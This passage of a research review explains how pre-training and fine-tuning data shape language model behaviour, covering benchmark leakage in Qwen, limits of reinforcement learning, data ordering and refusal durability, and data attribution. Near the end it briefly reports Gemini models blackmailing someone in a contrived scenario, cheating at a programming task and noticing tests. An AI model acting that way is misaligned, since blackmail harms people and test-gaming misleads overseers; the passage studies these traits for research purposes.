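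The researchers then trained Llama on worked examples that demonstrated these habits, and it improved about as much as Qwen. This worked even when the examples reached wrong answers, so the habits mattered more than whether the answers were correct. Continued pre-training on mathematical text chosen to emphasise the same habits also helped Llama catch up.

That last result makes pre-training text a plausible source of Qwen's advantage. Outsiders cannot trace the advantage further because, as Zhao's team point out, Qwen's developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in its corpus.

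### Random rewards and leaked questions

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards given at random or for wrong answers, and its scores on MATH-500 still rose substantially. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from the same training. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever improved Qwen's scores must already have been in the model.

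Shao's team pointed to Qwen's tendency to reason in Python code without running it, which became more common during training and was associated with higher accuracy. That would be similar to what happened to Zhao's models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that Qwen had memorised the test.

They gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the model reproduced the rest word for word.

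| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions without seeing how they ended. The difference between the two AIME rows is hard to explain without leakage, since they are the same competition a year apart and the 2025 questions appeared only after Qwen2.5's release. Each row covers 30 questions, so the 20% is only six, but a model is very unlikely to guess the second half of six competition problems word for word.

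To test whether leakage explained the effect of random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions that could not have been in any corpus. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve performance, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that leaked questions were the main reason for the gains on MATH-500.

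The leak is well established, but its role in the random-reward effect is less certain. Long sums differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new, and a model that switches to a better style of working may have less to gain on them. Wu's team also found that Qwen's base model does far worse on questions in the official chat format than on plain ones, and that much of its apparent improvement from reinforcement learning came from closing this gap.

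Later studies have not agreed on a mechanism. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen's internals and describes random rewards as switching the model from reasoning to memorised shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that do not appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and argues that random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, or how widely it spreads its probabilities.

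On any of these accounts, reinforcement learning can raise benchmark scores by drawing on text the model saw in pre-training, without teaching it any new mathematics. The many results that rely on Qwen2.5 and older public tests need to be confirmed on a second model family or a new test before they count as strong evidence.

### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue's team asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per try, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

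An invented example with two problems shows why the number of tries matters.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one try | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, one try | 1% | 0.001% |
| Average, one try | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average, 256 tries | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for a user who asks once. But it has practically lost the ability to solve problem B.

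Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained with reinforcement learning. With a single try at each problem, the trained versions did better, in one case by nearly 30%. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, another mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version after 128 tries. The base models also gave reasonably high probability to the reasoning that the trained versions wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made models more efficient at finding solutions the base models could already produce.

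Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely solved. They found at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, and for five of the six clear cases in AIME. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass a set of tests.

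Reinforcement learning does not have to reduce coverage. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the KL-penalised optimum raises the probability of a correct answer to every problem, so pass@k should rise for every $k$. Coverage must be falling because training uses a limited sample of problems and reinforces whichever approach works on those, at the expense of others. Zhao's results fit this explanation, since a stronger KL penalty stopped the decline in pass@64.

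Others have found that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It then solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title responds to Yue's, argues for presenting problems in a planned order. Even Zhao's billion-parameter models solved more AIME problems over 64 tries after training on school mathematics. Wu's team say that training with correct rewards took Qwen past its base model's limit on new arithmetic problems. However, they measured that limit at 16 tries, and Yue's base models often needed many more to catch up with the trained models.

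Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. No finite number of failures proves that an ability is absent. If a base model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. And if training raises the chance of a correct solution from one in a million to one in two, the base model could "already" solve the problem, but too rarely to be useful. Yue's finding is good evidence about fairly short training runs on open models from 2025, but weak evidence for a permanent ceiling. Yue's team expect that longer training, or training in which a model acts over many turns, might do better.

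They also found that one method, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one, reliably widened coverage. This fits the basic constraint because those solutions contain steps the weaker model might never have found.

### Putting worked reasoning into the corpus

If reinforcement learning depends on what a base model can already do, developers could prepare a model for it by adding reasoning examples to the pre-training data. Zhao and colleagues tested a simple version of this by including one, two, four or eight copies of TinyGSM in pre-training. More copies led to higher accuracy after reinforcement learning. The model trained on eight copies also improved the most during reinforcement learning, reaching 60% on GSM8K.

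*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter et al., 2025) compared models pre-trained with and without reasoning data. The models pre-trained with it stayed ahead after later training, and extra supervised fine-tuning on reasoning did not fully make up for its absence in the others. Wu's team summarises work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that mid-training Llama models on high-quality mathematical text improved them both before and after reinforcement learning. This agrees with Gandhi's results with Llama.

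The pre-training corpus therefore seems to limit what reinforcement learning can teach, but developers can change that limit by changing the corpus. If the corpus already contains millions of worked solutions to problems like those used in reinforcement learning, though, the model unsurprisingly has less left to learn from that training.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

The best evidence against a tight limit comes from the largest AI companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pre-training losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He regards most other methods as ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and proposed that companies use the loss to help pace AI development. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that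 the loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind the reply. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
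| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by 22 points, although their losses are within about 0.002 of one another. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores below o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that the loss sets a rough minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum.

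This rules out the idea that pre-training loss determines how capable the finished model will be, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught o3 anything its base model couldn't already do. Yue's account predicts much the same pattern, with large gains on a single try from a base model whose loss has not changed. Distinguishing the two explanations would require giving the base models hundreds of tries at the same problems, and outsiders don't have access to those models. Reasoning models also write much more before they answer, so some of the difference may come from the extra computation they use when answering.

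Two models with equal loss may have been trained on different corpora. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its losses on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Average loss on one company's code could easily be the same for two models that had seen different amounts of worked reasoning. Models that look alike before reinforcement learning can still diverge during it, as the base models trained on Zhao's two mixtures of TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 did after starting with similar choices of format.

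Still, a 22-point gap is too large to dismiss, and these companies train at a very different scale from the academic experiments. Zhao's team used questions from one or two datasets, while Anthropic has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That gives a model many more chances to learn the intermediate steps of a hard task. The limit that Yue's team found after a short run on school and competition mathematics may therefore be different at that scale.

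The timing of progress also suggests that reinforcement learning was responsible for it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its capabilities index has grown nearly twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. OpenAI's pre-training loss was then falling by only about 0.022 a year. But Cotra and Denain calculate that since February 2026 it has been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Kaplan's examples all come from the earlier period, when reinforcement learning was improving quickly and pre-training was not. It is much harder to tell which of the two is responsible for a new ability in the models of 2026.

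## Does it matter when the model sees the data?

Developers choose the order of the training text as well as its content. Recent recipes raise the share of mathematics and code in the later stages, according to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026). In the paper's measurements, difficult texts did most to move a model towards its final parameters in the middle of training, which only partly supports saving hard material for the end.

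When a model sees a text may affect both how much the text changes its behaviour and how well that change survives further training. Tice's documents about AI, for example, changed the base model more when they came late than when they came early, but post-training then reversed more of the change.

### Six models that differed only in their last text

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether the data at the end of pre-training affects how a model responds to later training. They made six copies of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens of training, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text: ordinary web text, web text selected with a different filter, writing about how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics or AI-written educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios,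 unsafe draft answers, and criticisms or revisions of those drafts.

All six copies then had the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen for general helpfulness. After SFT, the copies were closely matched on refusal, ability and following instructions. The copy that ended on web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests, and the copy that ended on safety text refused 88.2%. DPO then cut the first rate by 32.2 percentage points, to about 57%, and the second by 24.0 points, to about 64%. A developer who tested the two models after SFT would have had no reason to expect this difference.

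The researchers repeated the comparison in several ways. The table shows how many percentage points the models' refusal rates fell, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Later training | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO, with both kinds of text in opposite orders | 35.9 | 20.9 |
| DPO, on Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
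| Reinforcement learning, number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |

The second row is the best evidence that order matters. Both models trained on the same 500 million tokens of safety text and the same 500 million tokens of filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The model that trained on the safety text first lost about as much of its refusal behaviour as models trained only on web text. In the reinforcement learning tests, the two models learned the arithmetic equally well, so the model that kept more of its refusals did not keep them by learning less. The Pythia result is weaker evidence because those two models already differed by about five points after SFT.

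AI-written educational text also seemed to help. After DPO, the copy trained on it last did not differ significantly from the safety copy in its overall refusal rate. The writing about AI behaviour contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so it is unlikely that the safety copy was just repeating phrases it had recently seen.

About two-thirds of the difference in the first row comes from one of the three test sets. Lu's team also repeated SFT and DPO with three random seeds, but apparently didn't repeat the training on 500 million tokens that came before them, so the error bars leave out variation from that stage. More refusals also don't necessarily make a model safer. On OLMo 2, the safety copy refused more harmless requests too, and a classifier's ratings of how harmful the answers were showed at most a weak difference between the two copies.

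### How much text it takes

The effect shrank when the 500 million tokens were a smaller share of training. When Lu and colleagues added them after 49 billion tokens, the safety copy kept 9.1 points more refusal than the web copy. (This is slightly more than the first row of the table implies, because it includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text.) After 504 billion tokens the advantage was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and after 4 trillion it was about 0.5. The effect also shrank when they added less text. After 49 billion tokens, adding 50 million still had a clear effect, but adding 5 million had almost none.

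The share of training therefore seems to matter more than the absolute amount. If so, a developer would need a lot of safety text to get the full effect in a current model. One percent of Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pre-training tokens is 55 billion, more than its whole SFT dataset.

The decline may also be partly due to there being less room for improvement. After 4 trillion tokens of pre-training, even the web copy still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO.

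### Starting safety training earlier

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety text first appears. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety text consisted of the rewritten pages, refusal conversations and warning tags from *Safety Pretraining*. One model had it from the start. Two others had it only after 20% or 60% of the run, and until then trained only on text rated safe. A fourth trained only on text rated safe for the whole run.

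The best starting point depended on whether the researchers generated text with ordinary sampling or with SafeBeam, a search that keeps ten possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the warning tag.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
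| Attacks with optimised strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Starting early also made it easier for a probe to separate safe from unsafe text using the model's internal activity, especially when the training text included warning tags. SafeBeam relies on the model predicting those tags, which may be why it benefits from longer training on them. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model, but starting the safety material at 0% of training was not generally best either.

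These results don't conflict with Lu's. Sam's team varied how early the safety material was introduced, but kept it in the mix until the end of pre-training for all three models that had it. Lu's order swap tests what happens if safety text comes early and then stops. Starting earlier also meant more safety material, since the three models trained with it for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens. Quantity alone can't explain the results, because the model with the most safety material was often not the safest. But each starting point had only one pre-training run, so the differences between 0%, 20% and 60% could partly be chance.

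### Mixing fine-tuning data into pre-training

Developers could also put some of the fine-tuning data into the pre-training corpus. Lawrence Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this helps a skill survive later fine-tuning. They pre-trained small models on 10 billion tokens of C4, trained them on a second dataset, such as texts about music, and then fine-tuned them on a third, such as chemistry. For some models, the pre-training data included up to one full copy of the second dataset.

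When the music training continued until it stopped helping, all the models predicted music about equally well. After the chemistry training, the models with early exposure to music were better at predicting it, and those with more exposure forgot less. As in Lu's experiment, a test before the last stage would not have shown the difference.

The models with early exposure had also trained on more music in total, so the team ran a second test in which every model saw each music token exactly once. Moving some of the music data into pre-training made the models worse at music right after the second stage, but better at it after they had then trained on chemistry. A developer who wants good performance at both points would split the data between pre-training and the second stage. The pattern held for both music and instruction data, and for models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters.

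The researchers explain this with a simple network, in which each feature has a strength $w_1w_2$, the product of two adjustable numbers. For one feature whose correct strength is $s$, the loss is $(w_1w_2 - s)^2$, and each training step changes $w_1$ in proportion to

$$-2\,w_2\,(w_1w_2 - s)$$

If both numbers are zero, the change is zero, so a feature that is missing when the music training begins stays missing. The network can then improve at music only by altering features that other subjects also use, and chemistry training overwrites those. Even a small share of music in pre-training can create features that only music activates, and training on chemistry doesn't change them because chemistry text never activates them. The effect of a very small amount of text that someone plants in a corpus can also survive later training, perhaps for a similar reason.

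Real networks don't start at exactly zero and can learn new features during fine-tuning, so the contrast is smaller in practice than in the theory. Lawrence Feng's team measured only how well the models predicted text, and did not test preference learning, reinforcement learning, or whether a trained refusal lasts longer.

### When fine-tuning data runs short

Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, asked whether early exposure also makes a model better at the task it is fine-tuned for. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5% of them from a specialised dataset of 300 million tokens. The number of passes through a dataset of size $|D|$ is

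$$E = \frac{T\,\delta}{|D|}$$

where $T$ is the total number of tokens and $\delta$ is the dataset's share. At 5%, that is 33 passes. They then fine-tuned each model on the same dataset until it stopped improving.

The best mixed models, which were trained on the specialised data in both pre-training and fine-tuning, had a 2.0% lower loss on music notation, 1.5% lower on mathematical proofs and 0.8% lower on chemistry than models trained on it only in fine-tuning. These differences are small, but matching them with ordinary pre-training would have taken much more compute. For music, the ordinary model needed 1.75 times as many pre-training tokens to match the mixed one. For proofs, the mixed model beat an ordinary model three times its size. The mixed models also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning.

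The likely reason is that a model soon memorises a small dataset when fine-tuned on it. During pre-training, the surrounding web text slows this down. The music model that had already seen its data 33 times overfitted less during fine-tuning than the model seeing the data for the first time. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data helped the ordinary model but did not close the gap between the two.

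Early exposure was not always best. With only 30 million tokens of music, adding them at a 1% share during the last 20 billion tokens of training worked best, which gives about seven passes over the data. A 0.1% share from the start gives the same number of passes but did worse, so repetition can't fully explain why timing matters. With 3 million tokens, the model trained on the late schedule saw the data 67 times and overfitted badly.

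Both studies mostly spread their "early" data throughout pre-training, including the last part, so they give little evidence about text that appears early and then stops. Text of that kind lost its effect in Lu's order swap. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) comes closer to testing this case. It reports lasting gains in question answering when models trained on abstract data before ordinary language, though further training on the abstract data did not reliably help. A skill learned first may therefore last even if a tendency to refuse does not, but nobody has compared the two in one experiment.

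### Do models spring back to their pre-training?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned behaviour is fragile because pre-training uses so much more text than fine-tuning. They use the term "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to its earlier behaviour. "Resist" is a metaphor, and the argument doesn't require a model to want to stay as it is.

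The argument treats prediction as compression. An ideal code needs $-\log_2 q$ bits to store a token to which the model gave probability $q$, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. A model that predicts a text well can therefore compress it well. A model has limited capacity, so when it has to compress several datasets at once, it saves the most bits by favouring the largest. Ji's team derive that if a little new data disturbs the model, the damage to its fit with each older dataset is inversely proportional to the size of that dataset:

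$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here $D_1$ is the pre-training corpus, $D_2$ is the fine-tuning data, and each $\Delta$ is the change in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further. Olmo 3's pre-training corpus is about 120 times the size of its SFT data, so the model's fit to the SFT data should worsen about 120 times as much as its fit to the pre-training corpus.

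But the derivation assumes the model trained on all the data in one pool, so that order makes no difference. Order did matter in Lu's swap, where two models trained on the same text in different orders lost 21 and 36 points of refusal. The size of a dataset therefore can't be the only thing that determines how well its effects last.

In the first of two kinds of test, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT and collected each one's responses. They then trained later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. However, some of the gaps were tiny. The two directions also used different responses as targets, so the earlier responses may have been easier to predict.

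In the second test, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more examples in the first round started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The drop was steep at first and then levelled off. It was steeper in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training.

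This shows that a little contrary training can undo a lot of fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence that models return to their pre-trained behaviour. The second round of data taught the models to be unsafe or negative, so they would have moved in that direction even if pre-training had no influence. A return to a common starting point should also have brought the models' scores together, so it doesn't explain why the models with the most positive training ended up with the lowest scores.

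Lu's results also cast doubt on the idea that more pre-training always makes fine-tuning less durable. The web copy pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens finished DPO at 85% refusal, so it lost at most about 15 points, while the copy pre-trained on 49 billion lost 32. DPO for helpfulness is much milder than training on unsafe answers, which may explain the difference.

### Can a model have too much pre-training?

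In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a different drawback of long pre-training. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as the version trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

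To find out why, the researchers pre-trained much smaller models for different lengths of time, then added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pre-trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. Beyond some point, this growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of pre-training on more text.

They show how this can happen in a simple network that learns its features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning the $n$th feature, with strength $\sigma_n$, lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$. But it also gives the noise another feature to disturb, which adds about $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$, where $d$ is the size of the network and $\gamma$ the amount of noise. The net change in the loss is

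$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.2. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss after noise by 0.15, but learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Longer pre-training adds weaker and weaker features, so eventually each new one raises the loss after noise.

A lower learning rate in fine-tuning limits the damage, but can leave the model worse at the new task. This may partly explain why Sun and Dredze found no such decline in checkpoints of the same OLMo-1B model. They used only 6,000 examples for each task, and the gains that appeared only after fine-tuning levelled off after about step 424,000.

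This sensitivity could also explain Ji's TinyLlama result, even if the model has no tendency to revert towards its pre-training data. If longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive to every change in its parameters, later fine-tuning towards the opposite behaviour would also undo its earlier fine-tuning faster.

It is unclear how far the problem extends to larger models. Springer's team did not find it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, the larger Olmo 3 model, at about 170, is well below that threshold. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is much closer at about 1,900.

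## How can a behaviour be traced to pre-training?

To trace a behaviour, researchers start with something a model has already done and try to find which part of its training was responsible. This is the reverse of changing a corpus and watching for a change in behaviour. Researchers have four main methods for tracing, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

| Method | What a positive result shows | Main weakness |
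|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data for matching text | The model trained on the same words | The text may have had no effect on the behaviour |
| Estimating the influence of single documents | Which documents probably make a response more likely | Costly and approximate |
| Testing one model after each training stage | When the behaviour appeared | Doesn't identify the text |
| Training matched models on different corpora | The difference in text caused the difference in behaviour | Very costly |

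Comparing matched models, like those Tice's team trained on different writing about AI, gives by far the best evidence. But researchers have to guess a cause before they can test it this way, and the other methods are mostly useful for finding good guesses.

### Searching for matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For OLMo 2 32B, it covers 4.6 trillion tokens of training data from every stage. The tool finds the longest stretches of a response that occur word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones and shows up to ten documents containing each. This takes about 4.5 seconds because Ai2 has sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. Sorting puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the tool can find them in about 42 steps by halving the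 remaining list each time.

A match also shows which stage of training included the matching text. When an OLMo model solved a problem from the 2024 AIME competition, OLMoTrace found one line of the calculation in the post-training data. But the model might have written the same line without training on that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes.

The search misses anything the model rewords. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly on code snippets of more than 15 tokens with renamed variables, because every new name interrupts the match. Opinions are even harder to trace, because an opinion can come from thousands of documents without repeating a sentence from any of them. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on OLMo 2's moral judgements and found little overlap with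 the training data. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% in the decision, though the decision's share was bound to be small because a decision is presumably only a few words long.

### What an influence function calculates

An influence function estimates how the probability of a response would change if the corpus contained an extra copy of a document $z$:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

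Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ is the loss on the document, and $f$ is the log-probability of the response. The negative gradient of $L$ gives the direction in which training on the document would push the parameters. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the movement larger in directions where the rest of the corpus hardly constrains the parameters, and smaller in directions where it constrains them more. The gradient of $f$ converts the movement into a change in the response's log-probability. Dividing by the number of training documents gives the effect of one copy of the document.

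Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and is trained on 100 data points that average 5, with a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ for each point $x$. Training gives $\theta = 5$, and $H$ is 1. For a new data point at 25, the gradient is −20, so the formula predicts that adding the point to the training data will raise $\theta$ by 20/100, or 0.2. Retraining on all 101 points raises it by 0.198.

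For a language model with 52 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Researchers also need the gradient of every document they want to score, which for a full corpus takes about as much computing as pre-training.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the method to language models of this size. They approximated $H$ by treating the layers as independent, and ignored the attention parameters. They also compressed the gradients of the responses so that they could use one scan of the text for dozens of responses. They could still scan only a fraction of the corpus, typically about 10 million passages of 512 tokens.

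In small models, the highest-scoring passages mostly shared words with the response, while in large ones they shared its subject. For example, one response was a superintelligent agent's plan for making paperclips. For the 810-million-parameter model, a top passage was just the word "paper" repeated. For the 52-billion-parameter model, nearly all the top passages came from articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

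When the response was a famous quotation, the most influential passages contained the exact words, but ordinary responses had no such source. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response, so the rest was spread very widely. Most responses therefore can't be traced to a single document.

The formula describes only small changes around the finished parameters. If a story helped a model form a concept early in training but later text made the story redundant, the story could get a low score even though the model would have developed differently without it. Grosse's team also applied the formula only to base models, so their results help explain why a response was possible before fine-tuning, but not why the finished assistant gave it.

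### Do the scores find the right documents?

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested several methods on a case with known answers. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents containing invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from that fact's documents. With one document per fact, Grosse's method found the right one 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found only 45% of them, and another popular method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. A plain word search did well throughout, although the invented names made the right documents easy to find this way.

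Gradient-based methods can miss documents that state a fact, partly because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Once the model predicts a fact with 99% confidence, the token that states it contributes almost no gradient, and the document's other tokens dominate. The share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when this factor was removed and only the highest-scoring tokens were counted. Researchers have not agreed on a best method, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* cites a benchmark on which no method was best at every task.

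A more practical test is to delete the top-scoring documents and train again. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) did this for a small model's toxic output. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the corpus cut it by 33% but worsened perplexity by 21%. Suppressing only the clusters of tokens most closely linked to toxicity worked far better, reducing it to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. The document scores had mixed abusive passages with common words and stray tokens in harmless text.

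Matlin and Chakraborty had earlier applied influence functions to the pre-training data of Olmo 3. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), they sampled 5.68 million of about 1.26 billion documents. Literature and other writing about personal relationships had an unusually strong influence on answers to a test of social reasoning. They then made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, and its score on this test fell further than when it unlearned random ones. That supports the ranking of documents by influence, but Matlin and colleagues treat unlearning only as a first check, since suppressed abilities can come back. Retraining without the documents would be a better test.

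### Tracing a behaviour to preference data

Some behaviours can be traced to post-training data rather than pre-training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied Dolci, Ai2's dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, published with Olmo 3. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active on the preferred responses than on the rejected ones, and predicted that DPO would make those features more common. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed, and predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%.

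DPO made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this to preference pairs in which the request was presented as part of a story, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a related experiment on OLMo 2 7B, in which removing the suspect pairs and retraining reduced a similar problem by 63%. Keeping the pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced it by 78%. These results are causal evidence because the researchers retrained the model, and repeating DPO takes much less compute than repeating pre-training.

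Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also describes a group of preference pairs that taught the model to write fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Someone who saw only the finished model would probably have attributed this behaviour to web text in the pre-training data. Ai2 points out that Goodfire could find the pairs because the preference data, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints are public.

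### Gemini after SFT alone

Researchers can see when a behaviour appears by testing checkpoints from each training stage. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested Olmo 3 7B in this way. The base model was unsafe, two rounds of SFT made it safer, and DPO made it less safe again. But a behaviour that first appears after fine-tuning may still come from pre-training. In Itzhak's experiment, some biases became visible only after fine-tuning, yet the base model largely determined their direction.

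In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only Gemini's usual SFT to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, awareness of being tested, refusals, cheating at a programming task and 50,000 real user prompts. The scores were "remarkably similar" on most measures.

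The experiment doesn't fully support the post's title, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. Both versions had the same pre-training and SFT, so the result shows their combined effect but not how much each contributed. Reinforcement learning may also have had an indirect effect, if a model already trained with it wrote some of the SFT responses. The team limits the claim to Gemini and says it may not hold for future versions.

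### Traits from the model that wrote the responses

Deleting the SFT examples that show a bad behaviour often fails to remove the behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* investigates why, using three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is 2026, blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

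The confusion about dates depended on the fine-tuning data, even though pre-training looks like the obvious cause, since a corpus collected before 2026 has no pages from that year. The team trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and varied only the model that wrote the responses, called the teacher. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher, the trained model showed both date confusion and blackmail. With Olmo's original responses, which came from other companies' models, it did not. With two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the trained model's scores also tended to follow the teacher's.

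The base model and prompts were the same each time, so the responses must have caused the difference in behaviour. A trait that seems to come from a model's own pre-training corpus may therefore come from a teacher model. The teacher could have learned the trait from its own pre-training, which would leave the question of which data produced it.

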